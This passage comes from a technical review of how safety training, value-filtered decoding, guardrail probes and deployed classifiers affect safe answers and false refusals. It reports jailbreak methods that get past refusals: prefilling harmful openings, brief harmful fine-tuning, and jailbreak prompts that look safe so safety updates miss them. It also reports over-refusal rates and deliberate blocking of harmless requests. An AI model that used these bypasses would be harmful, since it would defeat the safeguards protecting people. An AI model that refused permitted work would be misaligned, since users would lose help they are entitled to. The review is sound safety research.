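| Qwen3-8B | Original | 35.70 | 1.10 | 0.50 | 84.04 |
| | Stored answers | 0.83 | 1.33 | 14.92 | 83.31 |
| | New answers | 1.83 | 1.07 | 11.27 | 86.58 |

After Qwen3-1.7B was trained on new answers, its reasoning average was 0.6 points higher, but individual test scores changed more. They fell by 1.7 to 3.9 points on the two mathematics tests and GPQA, and rose by 4.5 and 6.1 points on two programming tests. The trained model also refused a fifth of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, while the original refused none.

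Fu and colleagues don't count how many prompts flipped from an answer to a refusal, but their figures give a narrow range. If the original model refuses a share a of the prompts and the trained model refuses a share b, the share that flipped is at least b − a and at most b. For Qwen3-8B trained on stored answers, that is between 14.4 and 14.9 per cent. For Qwen3-1.7B trained on new answers, a is zero, so exactly 20.8 per cent flipped. This is the most direct evidence so far that safety training changed answers that were already safe, and the change isn't visible in the reasoning average.

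The change barely shows on XSTest, where Qwen3-8B's refusal rate stayed near one per cent under both methods. WildJailbreak includes harmless prompts written to look like jailbreaks, so a model can apparently learn to refuse more prompts in that style while still answering XSTest's short questions about killing a Python process. A developer who checked only XSTest and mathematics would have found only one problem in the four trained versions of the two larger models, the loss of reasoning in one of them.

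### Wording and length

There is much less evidence about changes in style. Xie and colleagues compared a model's solutions to MATH500 problems before and after training, using two measures of shared wording and two of similar meaning. When they trained the model on refusals it had reworded itself, the average similarity on one measure of meaning was 0.802, where 1 means the same. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how similar two separate solutions by the original model would be.

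They attribute the low overlap in wording to stock phrases from training, such as "I should not answer this question". They found these phrases in answers to XSTest, but the overlap scores come from mathematics problems. If the phrases also appear in the mathematics answers, some of the drop in mathematics scores in the Safety Tax experiment may be due to refusals or cut-off reasoning rather than a loss of mathematical ability. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspected something similar on programming tests. Reading the failed solutions would show whether this happened.

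Sun and colleagues plot average response length during training and take its slight rise as a sign of fuller safety reasoning. But a developer can't tell from this average whether an answer about a train timetable has become longer. Although length is easy to measure, there is little evidence about this kind of change except benchmark averages, which mostly don't reflect it.

### Probabilities behind the same answer

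A model can give the same answer as before with quite different probabilities. Sun and colleagues measure this directly by running the original and the trained model over the same text. At each token position k, they average

KL(trained policy ‖ original policy), given the prompt and the first k − 1 tokens,

over all responses that are long enough. In their plots, the divergence is high on safety data throughout the response and very low on general data. This supports the claim that safety training can leave ordinary answers largely alone, even with no gate to switch it off.

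There are two reasons for caution. A divergence of 0.001 per token would still add up to 2 over a 2,000-token solution. Also, "general data" may not include harmless requests that sound dangerous. After this training, the model often refused such requests unless it had also been rewarded for answering them.

Jia and colleagues measured how safety training changes a model's next-token entropy on harmless mathematics problems. Entropy is higher when the model spreads its probability over more options. They took passages in which the original DeepSeek model reconsiders its reasoning, with words such as "wait" or "alternatively", and ran each trained version on the same passages. On AIME24 problems, entropy was 3.12 bits for the original, 2.73 after supervised training on STAR-1 and 3.00 after reinforcement learning. The original's entropy is equivalent to choosing among 8.7 equally likely tokens,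 and the supervised model's to choosing among 6.6.

Supervised training therefore changed the policy on harmless text, but accuracy on AIME24 was 46.3 per cent before training and 46.9 per cent after. Jia and colleagues link the lower entropy to weaker reasoning, but on the test where they measured it, reasoning did not get weaker. The entropy figure of 3.00 also does not prove that reinforcement learning stayed closer to the original policy, because two policies can have the same entropy while favouring different tokens. Measuring KL divergence from the original policy on the same passages would have shown which training method moved it further.

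The change that safety requires may be much more concentrated, mostly in the first few tokens of a response. Fu and colleagues compared a model with and without a safety instruction, using the model's own responses to harmful prompts. The difference in next-token probabilities peaked in the first ten tokens and faded after about thirty. Ordinary supervised training weights every token of a refusal equally, so much of the training signal comes from text that hardly affects whether the model refuses.

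### An update that mostly ignores safe inputs

The best evidence against the idea that safety training disturbs everything comes from *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024), which examines what that training does inside a network. The researchers worked mainly with an artificial language, where they could decide exactly which inputs were unsafe.

The artificial language is based on the observation that an instruction combines a task with an object. "Design" is harmless in "design a bicycle" and dangerous in "design a bomb", while asking for the history of bombs is fine. In the language, the object is a string of symbols generated by a random grammar. A task is a rule that replaces each symbol with another, and each input applies two tasks in a row. Certain combinations of tasks and strings count as unsafe.

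Jain and colleagues first trained a small transformer on the grammar and the rules, and then trained it to follow instructions. In safety training, they taught it to answer unsafe combinations with a special "null" symbol, which stands for a refusal, and to keep answering safe ones as usual. They tried supervised training, DPO and unlearning, which also lowers the probability of the unwanted answer.

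They then examined ΔW, the change training made to the first matrix of an MLP layer near the end of the network. They split ΔW into its strongest input directions vᵢ, with strengths σᵢ, and computed σᵢ(vᵢ · h) for each, where h is the hidden state of an input. Unsafe inputs gave large values along a few directions, while safe inputs gave values close to zero. Training therefore came close to satisfying ΔWh = 0 for safe inputs without the projection that null-space methods use to enforce it.

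Accordingly, the hidden states of safe and unsafe inputs moved into separate clusters. A single direction came to dominate the unsafe cluster, while the safe cluster kept roughly its old shape. Jain and colleagues also added more than the full ΔW to the original weights. With the ΔW from supervised training, this made the model more resistant to jailbreaks and preserved its performance on safe inputs. This is stronger evidence than the measurements alone because it shows the effect of enlarging the weight change.

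Still, safety training made the model more sensitive on safe inputs and less sensitive on unsafe ones. Jain and colleagues measured this sensitivity as how strongly the score of the model's most likely token responds to tiny changes in the input. Because it depends only on the scores at and around an input, training must have changed the scores at least near some safe inputs, even if the answers to those inputs stayed the same.

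Their checks on real models are less conclusive about safety training. They compared Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B with the chat versions Meta released, using 500 safe and unsafe instructions, and found similar clusters. But the chat versions had also learned to follow instructions, so the difference in weights reflects more than safety training.

The artificial setting also differs from the Safety Tax experiment in its training data, which may account for much of the conflict. Jain and colleagues kept training the model to answer safe inputs, whereas Huang and colleagues trained only on harmful prompts. Training on both kinds rewards the model for telling them apart. If it is trained only on refusals, it can lower its loss by becoming more likely to refuse any prompt.

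An update that leaves inputs that look safe untouched will also miss attacks that look safe. Successful jailbreaks in the artificial language produced hidden states much like those of safe inputs, so ΔW barely affected them and the model complied. Making the update respond to such attacks may be what teaches a model to refuse harmless prompts written in the same style, as in the results of Fu and colleagues.

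### A fair test

A clean experiment would hold four things fixed that these studies vary:

- **The starting model.** SafeChain cost s1.1-32B seven points on GPQA and the DeepSeek model one. To learn about already-safe answers, the experiment should also start from a model that refuses most harmful requests, unlike s1.1-32B, which complied with 60 per cent of them.
- **The data.** If one method trains only on refusals and another also sees harmless requests, the comparison mostly tests the harmless requests.
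- **The amount of training.** The number of updates, the learning rate and the computing time all affect how far the weights move. Matching the learning rate alone may be unfair to one method, so each should get an equal budget for tuning.
- **The level of safety.** With ThinkSafe, Qwen3-0.6B lost one point on reasoning when Lee and colleagues used an adapter, and seven points on a different set of tests when Fu and colleagues trained all the weights. But the fully trained version was also far safer on HarmBench. The adapter may have protected reasoning, or it may simply have changed the model less. Comparing checkpoints with equal attack success rates would help to separate the two explanations.

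The researchers would then give the original and each trained model the same harmless prompts, both ordinary questions and ones that look dangerous, and count the flips in both directions. They would also compute KL(original ‖ trained) at every token of the original's safe answers, including its refusals. Summing these values over each response and averaging over many responses gives the divergence between the two policies on the answers that training was supposed to leave unchanged.

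Two controls would make the results easier to interpret. The first is to run the original model twice, since Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that changing the batch size alone changed more than half of a small model's solutions. The second is to train another copy for the same number of updates on the original's own harmless answers, without any safety examples. Any drift in that copy comes from further training itself, so only drift beyond that amount can be attributed to the safety training.

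## Whether an unsafe turn can be recognised in time

A frozen backbone protects a safe answer only if the detector leaves it alone. SafeRI and *CLEAR* train and tune their gates without any proven limit on how many safe answers the gates may disturb. Einbinder and colleagues prove such a limit for value-filtered decoding, which they published in May 2026.

### Filtering tokens by value

The filter compares the value V of each prefix, its chance of a safe ending, with a threshold c that the developer chooses. The software writes each token as follows:

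1. It draws a token from the original model's probabilities.
2. A small network reads the model's hidden state and estimates V for the prefix with that token added.
3. If V is at least c, the token stays.
4. If not, the software draws 39 more candidates and keeps the first one whose value reaches c. If none does, it keeps the one with the highest value.

Apart from that last resort, the result is the filtered policy introduced earlier, with Z as the sum of the allowed tokens' probabilities:

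π_c(token) = π(token) / Z if V ≥ c, and 0 otherwise.

If every token passes on the first draw, the user gets exactly the response the original model would have generated with the same random numbers.

Several earlier methods reweight all the tokens instead:

π_g(token) is proportional to π(token) · exp(λV),

where a larger λ favours safe continuations more strongly. Suppose that a harmless question allows two next tokens with values of 0.99 and 0.98. A filter with c at 0.5 leaves their relative odds alone. Reweighting with λ at 10 raises the odds of the first against the second by about 10.5 per cent, although conditioning on safety would raise them by only 1 per cent. Reweighting can therefore change the wording of answers that were almost certain to be safe.

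It is also sensitive to small errors in V. If each estimate is off by at most η, the total variation between the intended and actual next-token distributions can reach tanh(λη/2), which is 0.24 for λ = 10 and η = 0.05. The filter's output changes only if an error moves a token across the threshold c, but even a tiny error can remove a likely token whose value is close to c.

### A bound on false interventions

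A false intervention occurs when the filter rejects a token in a response that would have ended safely. Einbinder and colleagues prove that, if the filter uses the exact values,

share of safe responses disturbed ≤ [c/(1 − c)] · E[(1 − p)/p | the answer is safe].

p is the probability that the original model answers a given prompt safely, so (1 − p)/p is the odds of an unsafe answer. E is the average of these odds over the prompts that received safe answers. The factor c/(1 − c) is the penalty for a stricter filter, and it rises from 0.11 at c = 0.1 to 1 at c = 0.5 and 9 at c = 0.9.

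The proof follows one prompt and tracks how suspicious the response looks at each prefix:

S = [(1 − V)/V] · [p/(1 − p)].

S is the current odds of an unsafe ending divided by the odds before the first token, so it starts at 1. By Bayes' rule, S also equals the probability of the prefix among unsafe responses divided by its probability among safe ones. Averaging S over safe responses weights each prefix's ratio by its probability among safe responses, which cancels the denominator and leaves the probabilities among unsafe responses. These sum to 1, so the average of S stays at 1 as the safe responses get longer.

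A martingale is a process whose expected next value always equals its current value, such as a gambler's money in a fair game. If the gambler starts with £1 and cannot go into debt, the chance of ever holding £10 is at most one in ten. Ville's inequality generalises this to any non-negative martingale that starts at 1, whose chance of ever reaching L is at most 1/L.

V falls below c exactly when S rises above

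L = [(1 − c)/c] · [p/(1 − p)].

Among safe responses to this prompt, the chance that this ever happens is thus at most 1/L, or [c/(1 − c)] · [(1 − p)/p]. Averaging over prompts gives the full bound. (When a safe response ends, V is 1 and S is 0, so the average can fall at the end. Ville's inequality still holds for an average that falls.)

The result is useful because it bounds the chance of ever raising a false alarm during a response, however long it is. With a fixed false-alarm rate per token, that chance grows as the answer gets longer.

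The earlier example with two openings shows how closely the bound fits. Opening A (probability 0.8) is always safe, and opening B (0.2) is safe half the time. With p at 0.9, S drops to 0 after A and rises to 9 after B. Eight out of nine safe responses open with A and one opens with B, so the average of S over safe responses is still 1.

| Threshold c | Effect of the filter | Bound | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
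| 0.6 | Rejects B | 0.167 | 0.111 |
| 0.4 | Allows B and rejects only its unsafe ending | 0.074 | 0 |

When c is just above 0.5, the bound and the true rate are both about 0.111, so no tighter bound based only on c and p could hold in general.

The average over prompts also simplifies to the overall unsafe share divided by the overall safe share, because each prompt contributes safe answers in proportion to p, which cancels the p in the denominator. On HH-RLHF, one of the three datasets in the experiments, the original model answers safely 84 per cent of the time, so the ratio is 0.16/0.84, or 0.19. To guarantee that the filter disturbs no more than 5 per cent of safe answers, c could be at most 0.21. The filter would then have to allow any token that left at least a 21 per cent chance of a safe ending.

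On traffic where 99.9 per cent of answers are safe, the same guarantee would permit a threshold of 0.98. The bound therefore allows a strict filter on ordinary traffic but only a lenient one on prompts that often lead to harm.

### Calibration when the values are estimates

The exact value of a prefix is unknown, and estimating it by sampling would require generating many continuations at every step. Einbinder and colleagues therefore train a network to estimate it, using 5,000 prompts with 16 or 24 sampled responses each. The network's estimates are good for ranking responses but poor as probabilities. Their expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed rates of safety, is between 0.13 and 0.20. The training probably explains part of this error, since it gives unsafe examples more than twice the weight of safe ones.

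The bound no longer holds with such errors, because S is not a martingale when its values are wrong. If the network consistently underestimates safety, for example, many more safe responses will fall below c than the formula allows.

Calibration on held-out answers restores a guarantee. The developer collects fresh answers from the original model, keeps the safe ones and records the lowest estimated value along each. A filter with threshold c would have disturbed exactly those answers whose lowest value is below c. For a permitted false-intervention rate α and n safe answers, the developer takes the highest threshold that leaves at most

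⌊(n + 1)α⌋ − 1

of the answers below it, where the brackets mean rounding down. With 860 safe answers and α at 5 per cent, that is 42.

This works for any network, however bad, because it uses only the ranking of the lowest values. With a poor network, the developer has to set a lower threshold, so the network misses more unsafe responses instead of triggering more false interventions.

The guarantee applies only if future safe answers come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. A developer who calibrates on English questions learns little about false interventions on Finnish ones. The guarantee is also an average over all safe answers, so a filter that disturbed every safe answer about medicine doses and no others would meet a 5 per cent limit if those answers made up 5 per cent of the total.

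### Safety gained and answers changed

Einbinder and colleagues list three base models, Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma 4 E4B. They take prompts from HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, which contain many requests that invite harm. They compare the filter with ordinary decoding and three steering methods. Controlled decoding reweights 40 sampled tokens by exp(λV). CARDS accepts or rejects each token at random, with safer tokens more likely to be accepted. ARGS adds a multiple of V to each likely token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. All three methods use the filter's estimates of V, so the comparison tests the decision rule and not the detector.

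Similarity is measured as the cosine between vectors representing the meaning of each response and of the original model's response. In the plots for HH-RLHF, the filter stays much closer to answers that were already safe than the other methods do, and the other methods make some of those answers less helpful and less safe. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the filter again stays closer to the original, but its trade-off between safety and helpfulness is no better than that of the other methods.

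The table shows the share of responses that stay identical to the original and the share judged harmless. Without a filter, the harmless share is 84 per cent on HH-RLHF and 86 per cent on BeaverTails.

| Permitted false interventions | HH-RLHF, harmless | HH-RLHF, identical | BeaverTails, harmless | BeaverTails, identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.0 | 83.2 | 86.5 | 85.2 |
| 25% | 89.5 | 63.6 | 85.5 | 69.2 |
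| 45% | 93.5 | 44.2 | 90.0 | 48.2 |
| 65% | 96.0 | 31.4 | 92.5 | 31.0 |
| 85% | 96.0 | 12.8 | 95.0 | 15.0 |

When the filter is permitted to intervene on 5 per cent of safe answers, it leaves most responses alone but makes the model no safer. The clear safety gains come at settings that permit it to intervene on anywhere from a quarter to most of the safe answers. The measured rate of false interventions stays close to the permitted rate.

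For the other steering methods, the share of identical answers is zero. Part of that difference may come from how they use random numbers, since even two runs of the original model would seldom match word for word if their random numbers differed.

The headline safety results, which appear in a test of robustness to noise, have the same price:

| Dataset | Harmless, original | Harmless, filtered | Permitted false interventions | Identical responses |
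|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84.0 | 93.5 | 45% | 44.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76.0 | 93.5 | 85% | 11.6% |
| BeaverTails | 86.0 | 92.5 | 65% | 31.0% |

Out of every 100 responses on HH-RLHF, 84 were already safe. The filter may disturb about 38 of those to make 9.5 more responses safe, a ratio of four disturbed answers for each one gained. The ratio is just under four on PKU-SafeRLHF and almost nine on BeaverTails. At these settings, value-filtered decoding doesn't leave the original policy strictly unchanged on safe answers.

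Most of the disturbed answers presumably turn into other safe answers, which may be just as good. Helpfulness on HH-RLHF falls from 50 per cent at the 5 per cent setting to 45 per cent at the 45 per cent setting, but this difference could be due to chance. The score is also hard to interpret on harmful prompts, because the judging instructions count a moral refusal as unhelpful.

Filtering can also turn an individual safe response into an unsafe one, even though, with exact values, it can't lower the average safety on any prompt. In one published example, the original model responds safely to a question about drug equipment, but the filter rejects a token early in the response and the new continuation starts to describe how people make the equipment.

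In the noise test, Einbinder and colleagues add random errors to the estimated values, with a standard deviation up to twice that of the estimates themselves. Even at the highest noise level, 94.5 per cent of responses are harmless on HH-RLHF, 87.5 per cent on PKU-SafeRLHF and 89.5 per cent on BeaverTails. The filter beats controlled decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons, but they set λ to only 0.2, which raises the odds of a token that guarantees a safe ending by just 22 per cent relative to one that guarantees an unsafe ending.

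The test measures harmlessness, not how many safe answers changed. Noise should increase false interventions, because a single low estimate anywhere in a response can trigger one. The filter may therefore stay safe under noise partly by interrupting more answers.

The safety scores also depend heavily on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which both labels the responses that train the value network and judges the final responses. If it mislabels some kind of harmful answer as safe, the network learns to allow that kind of answer and the evaluation counts it as a success. The researchers agreed with its labels on 256 of 280 examples, or 91.4 per cent. This agreement is good, but the remaining 8.6 per cent is about as large as two of the three safety gains.

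### How early the warning comes

The value network's accuracy at different stages of a response affects whether a gate can act in time. Einbinder and colleagues average the network's safety estimates over each quarter of a response and predict an unsafe ending if the average is below 0.5. The false-alarm rates below follow from their published precision and recall.

| Dataset | Unsafe responses caught in the first quarter | Safe responses flagged in the first quarter | Unsafe responses caught in the last quarter |
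|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 70% | 3.4% | 69% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 78% | 3.7% | 76% |
| BeaverTails | 53% | 1.4% | 59% |

The network detects more than half of the unsafe responses from their first quarter, and giving it the full response hardly improves detection. This is encouraging for early intervention, although the first quarter may already contain harmful text.

If some prompts nearly always lead to unsafe answers and others almost never do, the network could get scores like these by judging only the prompt. It would then interrupt safe refusals much as a prompt gate does. Comparing its estimates for safe and unsafe responses to the same prompt would settle this, and would be easy because the training data contain many responses per prompt.

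### Thresholds that fail after an update

Freezing the backbone also protects the detector. A risk head or value network is trained on one model's hidden states, and its threshold is set for the scores those states produce. When developers replace the model, the same text produces different hidden states.

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) train linear probes to recognise harmful prompts from a model's hidden states, and set each threshold so that the probe flags 1 per cent of harmless prompts. They then swap in another version of the model, keep the probe and threshold unchanged, and measure the effect. Like the gate in *CLEAR*, these probes classify the prompt, not the response.

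In the worst case, replacing the pretrained Mistral-7B with its instruction-tuned version raised the share of harmless prompts the probe flagged from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent. The probe's ranking accuracy (ROC-AUC) fell only from 0.917 to 0.911, so a developer who checked only that figure would have concluded that the detector still worked.

ROC-AUC does not reflect the problem because it depends only on the order of the scores. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the order stays the same but more prompts cross the threshold. For normally distributed scores, a shift of 1.3 standard deviations raises the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to 15 per cent.

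The probe's false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one, the update from version 0.1 to version 0.2 of Mistral's instruction-tuned model. In that update, false alarms fell to about a twentieth of their former rate, but the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught also fell, from 73.8 to 36.5 per cent. In the ten comparisons where false alarms at least doubled, the probe caught more harmful prompts than before but wrongly flagged harmless users more often.

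The damage was greatest in the first set of nine comparisons, most of which went from a pretrained model to an instruction-tuned one. Further training of models that could already chat did less damage, with the false-alarm rate staying between 0.78 and 1.06 times its old value across four such steps. Shire and Kim caution that the two sets also differ in how the models process the prompts, so the kind of update may not fully explain the difference.

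False alarms can rise most on harmless requests that sound dangerous. After the worst update, a probe on one middle layer flagged 48.0 per cent of the harmless XSTest prompts, up from 5.3 per cent.

### Safety adapters move harmless prompts

Shire and Kim also train LoRA adapters on the pretrained Mistral model, using either general instructions or safety data. The table shows the share of harmless prompts that the old probe flags at the old threshold, in whichever layer is worst affected. The target is again 1 per cent.

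| Adapter's training data | After 25 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| HH-harmless (safety) | 34.3% | 12.3% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | 21.3% | 10.5% |

Some HH-harmless conversations contain prompts from the evaluation, so PKU-SafeRLHF gives the cleaner result. With either dataset, the safety adapters disturbed the probe far more than the general adapter did. The hidden states moved mostly in directions that don't affect the probe, but the rest of the movement pushed harmless prompts towards its harmful side. Each adapter was trained only once, so the exact figures could differ in another run.

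In Mistral, short safety training considerably changed the hidden states of harmless prompts. This complicates Jain and colleagues' finding, from experiments with an artificial language, that the weight changes from safety training barely affect how a model processes safe inputs. A change in hidden states doesn't necessarily change the answer, but it can cause a detector that reads them to block an answer that is still safe.

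SafeRI could have a small version of this problem within a single response, because its risk head was trained on the original model's hidden states but receives adapted ones whenever the adapter is on. A threshold that suits the original states could then keep the correction on too long or end it too soon. Measuring the head's false-alarm rate with the adapter on would show whether this happens.

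A developer can easily repair a threshold by running 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the new model and resetting the threshold to the score that 1 per cent of them reach. In the first nine comparisons, this brought the false-alarm rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target, but it doesn't always restore detection. After the worst update, the repaired probe caught 35.1 per cent of harmful prompts, compared with 39.6 per cent before the update.

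The stored prompts must all be harmless. When Shire and Kim put ten high-scoring harmful prompts into a set of 1,000, those ten used up the whole 1 per cent allowance. The new threshold was above the score of every harmless prompt, and the probe then caught at most 1.7 per cent of harmful ones. Value-filtered decoding has a similar weakness if its calibration set contains unsafe answers, because their low values lower the threshold.

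### False refusals in deployed systems

Companies also run separate classifiers beside a deployed model, which block or redirect an exchange when they detect danger, without changing the model's weights. Anthropic has published how often its Constitutional Classifiers refuse requests and how much computation they add. They cover a narrow area, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

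According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first generation of classifiers added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on harmless queries and 23.7 per cent to computing costs. Its successor refuses 0.05 per cent of harmless queries and adds about 1 per cent to computing costs when the main model is Claude Opus 4. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimated the first generation's cost from the average lengths of 1,000 real prompts and responses and Anthropic's public prices for models of each classifier's size.

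Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compare four designs on real traffic. The cost column sets the older design at 100.

| Design | Queries refused | Relative cost of the classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and response | 0.073% | 100 |
| One larger classifier that reads both together | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier first, larger one for suspicious cases | 0.036% | 27.8 |
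| Probe on the model's hidden states first, larger classifier for suspicious cases | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The older design in this table already refuses far less than 0.38 per cent of queries, so the new architecture can't explain most of the improvement since the first generation. Its main advantage is that the final system costs much less to run than the two before it, though it refuses slightly more often.

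The 0.05 per cent figure comes from a month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, ending on 1 January 2026, in which the classifiers scored the traffic without affecting users. The figure includes all refused queries, even any that deserved refusal, so the false refusal rate was at most about 0.05 per cent.

The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the larger classifier. If it had blocked those queries itself, the system would have refused about 110 times as many queries as it did. A token gate could work the same way, using a risk head that takes little compute and triggers a closer check before anything changes the response. The check would delay only the flagged responses.

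These low rates don't hold for every subject. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards passed queries on some topics, including cybersecurity, to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. They triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. This figure isn't comparable with 0.05 per cent, because it includes requests that were correctly caught and because a session can contain many queries. If each session had 20 queries, each with the same independent chance of triggering the safeguards, 5 per cent of sessions would correspond to about 0.26 per cent of queries.

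Many of the false alarms were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company blocks even though they are probably harmless, because a few might not be. The company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier release. Later that month, after researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards, it added a classifier that flags harmless coding and debugging requests even more often.

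Better classifiers can recover some of these answers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology queries passed to the weaker model by about 85 per cent in testing. Yet Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking, and continued to block some harmless uses. On its help page for the Fable models, including the current Fable 5.2, Anthropic still tells users to expect frequent switches to the weaker model on routine cybersecurity tasks. Users still get an answer after a switch, but it comes from a different model's policy.

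## When the original safe answers are worth keeping

Total variation and KL divergence measure any departure from the original policy, whether training makes a curt refusal considerate or a considerate refusal curt. A developer who tries to keep these distances small on safe answers is therefore assuming that the original answers are good enough to keep.

The assumption is most plausible for a model that is already well aligned and has few failures left, which is the case Ma and colleagues argue from. A gate must also be able to detect those failures.

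### Safe answers that don't help

Refusal training teaches a model to judge the request, and the resulting answers can be poor whether the model complies or refuses. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example in which OpenAI's o3 model received two requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework material from a distance. It answered the neutrally worded request in full and refused the blunter one in a single sentence. The refusal was safe but no use to a licensed pyrotechnician. A method that corrects only unsafe answers would fix the full answer and leave the refusal as it was.

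Their alternative, safe completion, judges what the answer contains. OpenAI used it to train GPT-5. In a supervised stage, the model learns to choose between answering in full, giving only high-level information, and refusing with a reason and some alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

r = h · s,

where s is how well the answer complies with the safety policy and h is how helpful it is, both between 0 and 1. Offering a safe alternative counts as help. Suppose that a bare refusal has h = 0.1 and a refusal with useful alternatives has h = 0.6, and that both are fully safe. Their rewards are 0.1 and 0.6, whereas a reward for safety alone would treat them equally.

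With the standard KL penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. At β = 0.25, this raises the probability of the constructive refusal relative to the bare one by a factor of about 7.4. If the original model gave the bare refusal nine times in ten and the constructive one otherwise, the new model would give the bare one about 55 per cent of the time. Conditioning the original model on giving a safe answer would leave the ratio at nine to one.

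OpenAI also changed the policy that defines a safe answer. For illicit behaviour, the test is now whether a response would materially help someone do harm, so a broad overview of how thieves steal cars is now acceptable. Some old refusals are stricter than the new policy requires, and preserving them would keep a rule that OpenAI has abandoned.

To isolate the effect of the training, Yuan and colleagues built two models that differed only in whether they learned refusals or safe completions. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. Three to five people judged each pair of answers to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour:

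| Model | Answers judged safe | Judged more helpful than its rival |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair, safe completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

On a larger set of about 9,000 prompts, an automated grader scored the helpfulness of safe answers from 1 to 4. In the controlled pair, safe completion raised the score by more than a point on malicious prompts and slightly on harmless ones. The scale somewhat exaggerates the gain on malicious prompts, because a bare refusal gets a 1 by definition. The human preferences are better evidence, since the reviewers did not see OpenAI's policy.

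The remaining failures were also less severe. Among unsafe answers to 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7 per cent of o3's had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 14.7 per cent of GPT-5 Thinking's. In the controlled pair, however, safe completion made the model slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour.

Partial answers carry a risk that bare refusals don't. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 sets of prompts, each with a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task. High-level answers to the ambiguous prompts were often unsafe, because they could reveal a mechanism or a weak point even without step-by-step instructions. Answers that turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with that task were unsafe much less often.

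GPT-5.4 had the highest average usefulness, 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1 where unsafe answers count as zero. It had also generated the prompts, which may have given it an advantage. A perfect average is unrealistic because safe answers to malicious requests can offer only limited help.

### Better refusals from a frozen model

Defenders of the frozen backbone can reply that a gate may open on poor answers as well as unsafe ones. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) leaves the weights unchanged and adds two vectors to the hidden states of one layer. The first vector points from compliance with harmful requests towards refusal. The second points from bare refusals towards refusals that give a reason and suggest an alternative, and any overlap with the first is removed.

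Their gate opens when the prompt's hidden states align, on average, with the refusal direction. It therefore tends to switch on where the model was already inclined to refuse, which is close to the opposite of SafeRI's gate. At token i, the two strengths are

refusal: 1.5 · (1 − √(i/512)), and alternative: 1.0 · (1 + √(i/512))

for Llama-3.1-8B. By token 128, the refusal strength has fallen to 0.75 and the other has risen to 1.5, so the response should open with a refusal and move on to an alternative.

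Across four sets of harmful prompts, the share of Llama's responses that offered a safe alternative rose from 22.4 to 61.1 per cent. Llama answered 93.6 per cent of harmless XSTest prompts both before and after, and its GSM8K score went from 74.6 to 74.3. Qwen2.5's share of safe alternatives started at 84.3 per cent and fell to 83.1, so the method adds little to a model that already offers them most of the time.

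Some of the alternatives contain harmful information. On Llama, the unsafe share of responses with an alternative rose from 8.6 to 18.0 per cent. Responses with an alternative also became three times as common, so these unsafe responses rose from about 2 to 13 per cent of all responses to harmful prompts. Some of these prompts may have received harmful answers before, but the refusal rate hardly changed, so many of the unsafe alternatives probably appeared in responses that used to be plain refusals. For a prompt about a weapon, keeping the plain refusal might well have been better.

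### Refusals that rest on a few tokens

A preserved refusal may also be easier to break than it looks. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared chat models with the pretrained models they came from. They ran both versions over the same harmful answers to 330 requests and measured, at each token position k,

KL(aligned ‖ pretrained), given the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer.

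The divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Safety training had made the models unlikely to begin a harmful answer, but it had done much less to stop them from continuing one.

Training can make a harmful answer very rare by cutting the probability of its opening to nearly zero, even if the rest is still certain to follow that opening. Anyone who can supply the opening still gets the rest. This attack is practical because some services let users write the start of a response. In one test, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave no harmful answers when it wrote the whole response itself. It gave them 42.1 per cent of the time when the first five tokens of a harmful answer were supplied, and 57.0 per cent of the time with the first 40.

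The effect also works in the other direction. When Qi and colleagues made the pretrained Llama model start its answers with "I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6 to 16.4 per cent, without any safety training. Llama 2 is an old model, so we can infer little about current models from these figures, but they show that ordinary refusals are weak evidence of what a model will do once its answer has started badly.

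Further training can undo such refusals quickly. Six updates on 100 harmful examples raised the chat model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent. A developer who offers fine-tuning to customers can slow this by penalising changes to the first few tokens of the model's answers. With a strong penalty on the first five tokens and a weak one on the rest, the rate after the same kind of attack was 4.6 per cent, against 88.9 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning.

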